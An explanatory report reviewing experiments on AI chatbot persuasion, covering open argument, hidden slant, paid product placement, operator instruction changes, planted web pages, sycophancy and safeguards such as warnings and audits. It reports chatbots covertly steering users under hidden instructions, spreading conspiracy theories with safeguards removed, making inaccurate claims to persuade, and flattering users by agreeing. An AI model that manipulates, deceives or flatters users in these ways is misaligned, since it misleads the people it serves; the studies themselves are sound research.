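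Most of this research is about open persuasion, in which people can read and weigh the arguments, although they don't always know that the chatbot has been instructed to change their minds.

### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people rate how much they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot that argues for it, and then rate it again. A control group also rates the statement twice, but talks about something unrelated in between. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings:

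$$\text{effect}=\overline{y}_{\text{persuasion}}-\overline{y}_{\text{control}}$$

Researchers assign people to the groups at random, so both groups should start from about the same average. If both start at 50, and the treatment group ends at 63 while the control group ends at 51, the effect is 12 points, because the treatment group would probably have risen by one point without any persuasion.

A control group is especially important when a study recruits only people with strong beliefs. Some of them will have given an unusually high first rating, so their second rating will tend to be lower whatever they talk about. In one of two experiments in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 14.6 points among people who discussed it with a chatbot, and by 1.4 points among people who chatted about another subject, such as cats and dogs.

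Averages also don't show how much individuals changed. In that experiment, 23% of the people who started out leaning towards the theory ended up leaning against it after discussing it, compared with 1.5% of the control group. The rest still leaned towards it or were undecided.

### Debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several kinds of human persuader. In the first three of its four experiments, people in the UK discussed one of ten policy proposals by text, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The researchers instructed the models to persuade by giving information.

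The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. Some were ordinary online workers, and others had finished at the top of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the proposals they thought they could argue best and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The 19 canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically tried to persuade people in about 10,000 conversations over their careers. The best performers in each expert group could win up to £1,000.

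| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | Chatbots' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then tried to help the debaters improve. Forty-three of them spent eight hours practising with the AI, reviewing their old conversations and seeing what the AI would have written in their place. Their persuasive effect afterwards was 9.7 points, which was not significantly larger than before, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

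The AI no longer did better than the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly their length and speed. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the AI without limits produced 294 words in under a second. With the limits, the number of checkable claims it made in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Because the limits changed both length and speed, the experiment can't show which matters more, but it suggests that the AI's lead came from quantity rather than a better choice of words. Even with the limits, the AI equalled champions who had by then spent about 16 paid hours preparing.

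In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a conversation on another subject, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6p, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3p. The canvassers had to type every reply without pasting in prepared text, and they might have done better in speech. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, so these results don't show whether a chatbot would outdo a friend or a family doctor.

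Most of the change in opinion was temporary. When the researchers questioned 2,782 participants from the policy experiments again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

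Earlier research had found no such advantage for AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies comparing persuasive messages by LLMs and by people, and found almost no difference (a standardised gap of 0.02). Those studies used older models, and a fixed message gives an AI less chance to use its speed.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on why some chatbots persuade better than others. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 LLMs about political issues. The experiments covered 707 issues and varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the user.

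| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 |
| Training for persuasion, leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

For the persuasion training, the researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to teach a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model selected the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group without the money to train a large model could therefore build a persuasive chatbot.

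The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so the 3.5-point difference between them must come mostly from OpenAI's later training. That difference is larger than the 3.2-point gain the researchers would predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

Personalisation mattered less than many people had feared. Some models received the user's starting opinion and reasons, and others also received details such as age, gender and political party. None of these methods added more than one point to the persuasive effect.

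Chatbots were more persuasive when instructed to use facts and evidence than when instructed to tell stories or appeal to the user's moral values. Across the instructions, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is a correlation, and conversations with more claims may differ in other ways, but the later experiment with the slowed-down AI also supports the explanation that making more claims increases persuasion.

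More persuasive chatbots also tended to be less accurate. An AI model, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But when the March 2025 GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A model that has to produce 25 claims instead of 10 may run out of well-known facts and use details it has learned less reliably.

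The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would produce an effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. Conversations of this kind contained 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% in the average conversation. The user would therefore read six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

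The inaccurate claims may be a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason people change their minds. Telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

Inaccuracy did not seem to deter people either. In the comparison with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People who had heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Participants in Steyvers's and Warren's studies similarly could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

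### Conversations, single messages and campaign material

A chatbot can reply to objections, which a leaflet can't, but researchers disagree about how much more persuasive this makes it. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring a message to the reader was clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

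*Just the Facts* also tested a single message written to answer each person's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. The message had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation (plausibly anywhere from 58% to 101%). This is closer to the 2025 result than it sounds, because if a conversation is 41% or 52% more persuasive than a message, the message has 71% or 66% of the conversation's effect.

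In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, a chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates in experiments around elections in the US, Canada and Poland, and it changed people's preferences more than video adverts are usually found to. But *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) made a fairer comparison by testing a chatbot and ordinary campaign material in the same study, and found them about equally persuasive. Each raised support for giving in-state college tuition to immigrants without legal status by about 13 points at first, and about 5 points of that increase remained a month later.

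### Does trust in machines explain the effect?

People might accept a chatbot's arguments because they think a machine is impartial. Experiments on conspiracy theories are a good way to test this idea, because many believers distrust official sources.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a short conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

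Participants in that study had read that they would be talking to a neutral AI. *Just the Facts* removed possible causes of the effect one at a time, including the AI's apparent neutrality.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| People told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
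| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts did clearly worse than the standard one. It used stories, comparisons and appeals to feeling instead, which had little effect. The groups were too small to detect differences under about 6 points, so the warning about the AI's aim may have reduced the AI's effect somewhat.

Across three pooled experiments, belief fell by 2.1 points more for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. The researchers call this modest, but it implies a gap of about 8.5 points between people who said they trusted AI (6 on the scale) and people who said they didn't (2). People who trust AI may also differ in other ways that make them easier to persuade. Among people with fairly low trust, belief still fell by 10.7 points more than in the control groups, so trust can't be the whole explanation.

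A more direct test is to tell some people that the same chatbot is a person. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues told some of their 955 participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert. The description made no significant difference. In the expert group, 45% of participants clearly thought they had talked to a person, while 21% suspected an AI.

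Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected a chatbot to reduce belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when it was labelled as an AI, but found the opposite. Belief fell by about 7 points when participants thought they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a person. Participants also saw the supposed person as more neutral. The comparison leaves out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which could exaggerate the gap if doubters are harder to persuade. Still, neither study suggests that chatbots are persuasive because they are machines.

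AI labels don't seem to weaken written messages either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, policy messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the effect didn't differ significantly between messages labeled as written by an AI and those labeled as written by a human expert.

### Knowing what the chatbot is trying to do

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether this makes people harder to persuade. Their 1,500 UK participants discussed a policy with a chatbot that represented a campaign supporting it.

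| What people were told | Change in support (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 12.6 |
| That the chatbot was an AI | 13.1 |
| That it was an AI, and what its instructions were | 6.3 |

The AI label gave people almost no new information, since at least 98% of every group realised they had talked to a chatbot. The unlabelled group could therefore have seen the chatbot as neutral too, so the experiment can't show whether seeming neutral made it more persuasive. Boissin's and Ballot's experiments are better evidence on this, because many of their participants believed they were talking to a person.

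People learned from the instructions which position the chatbot would defend, how it would argue and that it was supposed to hide its aim. This roughly halved the effect. In *Just the Facts*, people who knew the AI would try to change their minds were nearly as easy to persuade as those who didn't. The instruction to hide the aim may explain part of the difference, because it gives people a reason to doubt the chatbot's honesty as well as its neutrality. Warnings may also work less well when people are shopping. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that "Sponsored" labels and a warning did little to protect customers from a chatbot that promoted certain products.

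DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested whether a chatbot is less persuasive when people think it is politically biased. They had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some people first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party, next to a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other side. This reduced the change in their beliefs by 28%. They argued back more, though they didn't write less or become more dismissive. Apparent neutrality therefore accounts for some of a chatbot's influence, but its arguments account for most of it.

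### Correcting false beliefs and spreading them

If arguments persuade people, true beliefs might have an advantage, since there is usually better evidence for them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

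| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The AI spread false beliefs about as effectively as it corrected them, unless instructed to stay accurate. Those instructions did little to reduce its persuasiveness when it argued against a theory. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to argue for a theory.

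In the experiment without safeguards, people rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it promoted a theory (4.11 out of 5) than when it opposed one (3.84). Their trust in AI rose in both cases, but slightly more when the AI misled them by promoting a theory. They saw the AI as equally unbiased whether it promoted or opposed a theory. One reason may be that they already found the theory partly believable, so an AI that supported it was agreeing with them. Judging the chatbot by how convincing or fair it seemed would not have protected people from being misled.

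After the researchers revealed the deception and a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Corrections in everyday life would probably work less well, because the people who spread a falsehood rarely admit to it.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking to an AI made people believe false claims less but did not make them better at spotting new ones on their own.

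### Persuasion outside experiments

In all these experiments, researchers paid or otherwise recruited people to read arguments they might have ignored at home. The policy conversations with expert persuaders typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants had to exchange at least two messages before they could leave. A campaign first has to persuade people to start the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion, but according to the study, such conversations rarely happen naturally.

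Participants also usually heard only one side. In an election, both parties can use the same models, and their effects may partly cancel out. The advantage would then go to the side that reached more people, or to the company that owns the models if it chose which positions they promoted. A person with a question about health or history may hear no opposing view, because few people consult a second source after a convincing answer.

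## Can a trusted chatbot influence people without their noticing?

Companies, advertisers and political groups can slant a chatbot's answers, often without users noticing. In experiments, hidden slant changed people's opinions and purchases when they had asked about the subject or product themselves. But when researchers had a chatbot work arguments into ordinary conversations with people for eight weeks, their opinions barely changed.

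### Manipulation, persuasion and error

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) contrasts manipulation with persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. Errors can also mislead people, but they do so unintentionally.

Suppose a chatbot recommends a herbal tablet to someone who asks what to take for poor sleep. If it discloses that the maker pays for recommendations and gives the trial results, it is persuading the user. If it has confused two tablets, it has made an error. If it recommends the tablet because the maker paid, without saying so, it is manipulating the user. The user may read exactly the same words in the last two cases.

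Some cases are harder to classify. A chatbot may give true arguments but hide why it gives only those. Users can weigh each argument, but they can't take into account a purpose they don't know about. A model may also have picked up a political slant from its training text without anyone intending it. That is closer to error than to manipulation. But a consistent slant pushes every user the same way, so its effects add up across the public instead of partly cancelling out.

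### What is new about chatbots

| | Propaganda poster | Social media feed | Paid influencer | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the message | Everyone who passes | Each user sees a different mix of mostly public posts | All followers | Usually only the user |
| Does it adapt to the person? | No | The selection does, but the posts don't | Hardly | Every reply can |
| Do rival voices appear beside it? | Yes, if opponents can put up posters too | Usually, in other posts and comments | In comments, unless the influencer deletes them | Only if the answer includes them |
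| Who controls it | Whoever paid for it | The platform chooses, users write | The influencer and the sponsor | The company, and any business that adds instructions |
| Is there a record? | Yes, in public | Of the posts, but rarely of what one person saw | Yes, in public | In the user's history and the company's logs |

Much of the hidden influence a chatbot could have differs only in degree from what already exists. Social media feeds show different people different things, and some influencers hide their sponsors. Messages written for a single reader are new, and they can answer that reader's objections. They also leave no public copy, so a political party that would reply to a rival's poster may not know there is a message to answer.

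Chatbots are easier to investigate than influencers in one respect, because a researcher can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times and compare the answers.

### Slanted models

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a chatbot built on GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made it liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot and could then change it. Democrats with the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans with the liberal chatbot raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

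In the other task, participants asked about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. In five of eight comparisons with the neutral chatbot, the slanted chatbots moved opinions in the direction of their slant. The results were similar among people who had known nothing about the topic.

The three versions used similar persuasive techniques but stressed different things. The conservative chatbot talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about a fairer society. Checking individual statements for errors wouldn't reveal a slant like this.

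Of the participants who used a slanted chatbot, 54% recognised the bias. Recognising it didn't measurably protect them from its influence, although the study was too small to rule out some benefit.

Fisher's chatbots had explicit instructions to be partisan. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, also tested models without such instructions. These models often took strongly partisan positions on particular topics even when they looked moderate overall, but discussing a policy with an uninstructed model had no detectable effect on voters' views. A model told to argue for one side moved views by more than 10 points compared with an uninstructed one. Deliberate steering therefore seems a bigger risk than a model's default slant, at least in a single conversation.

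A chatbot's view can affect people who didn't ask for it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

### Paid placement

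The largest effects of hidden steering come from shopping experiments. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports two experiments in which 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a real Kindle catalogue. The researchers secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
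|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The accuracy scores are low mainly because most people noticed no bias, which was scored as zero. Only 22.3% of people with the persuading chatbot reported any bias, as did 14.6% of those with the chatbot told to hide its aim. Hiding the aim made the chatbot less persuasive, but people still chose sponsored books about twice as often as they would have by chance.

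These readers probably lost little, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and were no worse on average than the rest. When the researchers offered $1 in place of the book, people in every group were about equally likely to keep it. After people learned about the promotion, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuading chatbot.

Steering costs people more when the sponsored product is poor value. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models, when nudged, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. The paper also reports that a short request for a table countered the sponsored recommendations in 12 models.

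Companies' current rules aim to keep ads out of answers. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and appear separately, with a label. During the test, OpenAI also doesn't show ads near health or politics topics, or to users it believes are under 18. It chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to ads. According to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), the system works out what a person wants over several turns and runs an auction. By October 2026, more than 100,000 advertisers had used it and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

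If companies follow such rules, their ads should work more like the neutral list in the book experiment than like the persuading chatbot. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google promises clear labels in AI Mode, its conversational search service. But some of Google's tests make ads harder to recognize. One used ads that look like normal AI answers under the word "Sponsored" (Schwartz, *Google Testing Text Link Ads In Google AI Mode*, 2026). Another mixed sponsored and ordinary products, and Schwartz couldn't tell from screenshots which were which (*Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products*, 2026). Google also accepts ads for some medicines in its AI answers (Schwartz, *Google Ads For AI Mode & AI Overviews May Show Pharmaceutical Drugs*, 2026).

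Anthropic has ruled out ads in its chatbot. Its *Claude is a space to think* argues that someone who mentions poor sleep shouldn't have to wonder whether the reply is steering them towards a purchase. It adds that even ads kept separate from the replies would reward a company for keeping people talking. Anthropic makes its money from subscriptions and business contracts, so having no ads is also a selling point.

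Researchers are already designing auctions for ad space inside chatbot answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that people often fail to detect such ads and can find answers with ads at least as helpful as answers without them.

### Changes by the operator and planted pages

The company that runs a chatbot can change its behaviour for every user at once by editing its instructions. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla recount in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and began publishing the instructions, but this didn't stop Grok from praising Hitler in public posts after another update in July.

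Users noticed both incidents because the output was so strange. We can't infer much from these incidents about whether users would notice subtler changes, such as an instruction to prefer certain sources when someone asks about a war.

Outsiders can try to influence a chatbot's answers by publishing pages for it to find when it searches the web. Velez and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report from July 2026 on politicians trying to change what chatbots say about them. Models may be easy to mislead this way, since six of them gave invented statistics as much weight as valid ones in the test described earlier. There is much less evidence on how much planted pages change users' beliefs than on the effects of ads or slanted instructions. Velez and colleagues think biased sources could have larger effects than the hidden instructions they tested.

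### Sycophancy

A chatbot can also mislead people by agreeing with them. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training on human ratings tends to reward agreement. In Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories, the AI gained more trust when it promoted a theory, and people also found it more informative and collaborative.

Agreement from a sycophantic chatbot is weak evidence that a belief is right, though people may not realize this. Suppose someone is right about 70% of the beliefs they check with a chatbot, and it agrees with 95% of the right ones. If it also agrees with 60% of the wrong ones, its agreement raises the chance that a belief is right from 70% to only 79%. If it agreed with just 10% of the wrong ones, the chance would rise to 96%.

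Ads and propaganda push people towards somebody else's view, and a user who dislikes that view may become suspicious. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with the view the user already holds, so it doesn't give them that reason for suspicion.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In most of these experiments, people used an unfamiliar chatbot for a single session. Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot, with web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered the main experiment. For the next eight weeks, the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week about anything they liked.

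For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. It was supposed to do this only when the subject came up naturally, and at most once per conversation. Everyone else used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.49. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden argument would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate could plausibly be anywhere from −1.6 to 3.7.

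Part of the reason is that people seldom saw the arguments. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economics story to the app, which raised the share to 60%. Even so, the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations.

The arguments also had little effect on the people who saw them. Among people who received one because of the hidden instructions, the estimated effect was twice as large as in the whole group, but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings saw more than twice as many of these arguments but were no more persuaded.

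Timing explains some of the remaining gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but people might have received a hidden argument weeks before the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect of receiving the hidden argument was about two fifths of the open conversation's. The comparison is rough because people's own behaviour determined who was in that group.

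People in the hidden-argument group noticed the persuasion slightly. On a five-point scale, they rated the chatbot about 0.13 points higher than the others did for trying to persuade them, and 0.12 points higher for bias. They were slightly less keen to recommend it or keep using it, but they trusted it as much as the others did and used it about as often. Those who had trusted it before the experiment shifted their views somewhat more than those who hadn't, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

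### What the experiment leaves open

These results should reduce the fear that a company could quietly turn its users against a policy by dropping hints into their daily chats. To have more effect, the company would have to raise the subject more often or argue harder, which users would be more likely to notice.

These findings are less reassuring about questions that people bring to a chatbot themselves. During the four-week warm-up, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which described it more favorably to some than to others. This moved attitudes about five times as far as the eight weeks of hints did (0.168 standard deviations against 0.034), and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. People who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar policy, as Fisher's participants did, or about which book or flight to buy are in much the same position.

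Small shifts can also matter if they affect enough people. Suppose half of the 10 million voters in a referendum use a chatbot that moves 1% of them from one side to the other. Those 50,000 people would change the margin by one percentage point. But the experiment doesn't firmly establish that the shift would be that large, and the researchers had chosen an issue on which they expected people to be easy to persuade. Conversations about elections or voting are also rare, making up about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

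Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies have not shown up in the real world. That absence is better evidence about open campaigning than about hidden influence, which people design to leave few traces.

A determined company could also do more than Velez and colleagues, who only changed the chatbot's instructions and deliberately kept those instructions restrained. They didn't train the model to persuade, and their participants knew they were in a study.

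### Safeguards and their effects

A simple warning can reduce a chatbot's influence on political attitudes. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss political issues with a model instructed to change their views. Some participants first read that developers or others can prompt LLMs to persuade, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. This warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%) and did not significantly reduce general trust in AI. Also telling people which side the model would argue for had no detectable added benefit.

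Everyone in that experiment talked to a slanted model, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would also make people resist a fair one. They also read the warning just before the conversation, and people may soon stop reading a notice they see every day. In the book experiment, labels and a warning made no significant difference. This may be because voters have a position to defend once warned, while a shopper with no particular book in mind has little reason to resist a suggestion.

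Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it by repeating the same prompts over time, even if users don't notice it. If a chatbot raises a subject such as basic income in 3.4% of conversations, an auditor who samples 100 of them has a 97% chance of finding at least one mention ($1-0.966^{100}$). The auditor would still have to know what to look for and compare the results with those from an unmodified version, since an ordinary chatbot may bring up basic income too. An audit could also miss instructions that apply only to certain users.

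Auditors can check a chatbot's behavior against its developer's published rules. Anthropic publishes a constitution that guides Claude's training, and OpenAI promises that ads don't affect answers. Neither proves that the model complies. Rules built into a model can work, as the instruction to use only accurate arguments did in the conspiracy experiments, but an operator who wants to mislead people can leave that instruction out.

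In principle, the law can bind such operators. The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to identify themselves and bans systems that use deceptive or subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Steering a patient towards a dangerous drug could meet that test. Steering someone towards an unwanted e-book, or shifting opinion by one point across millions of people, seems less likely to meet it.
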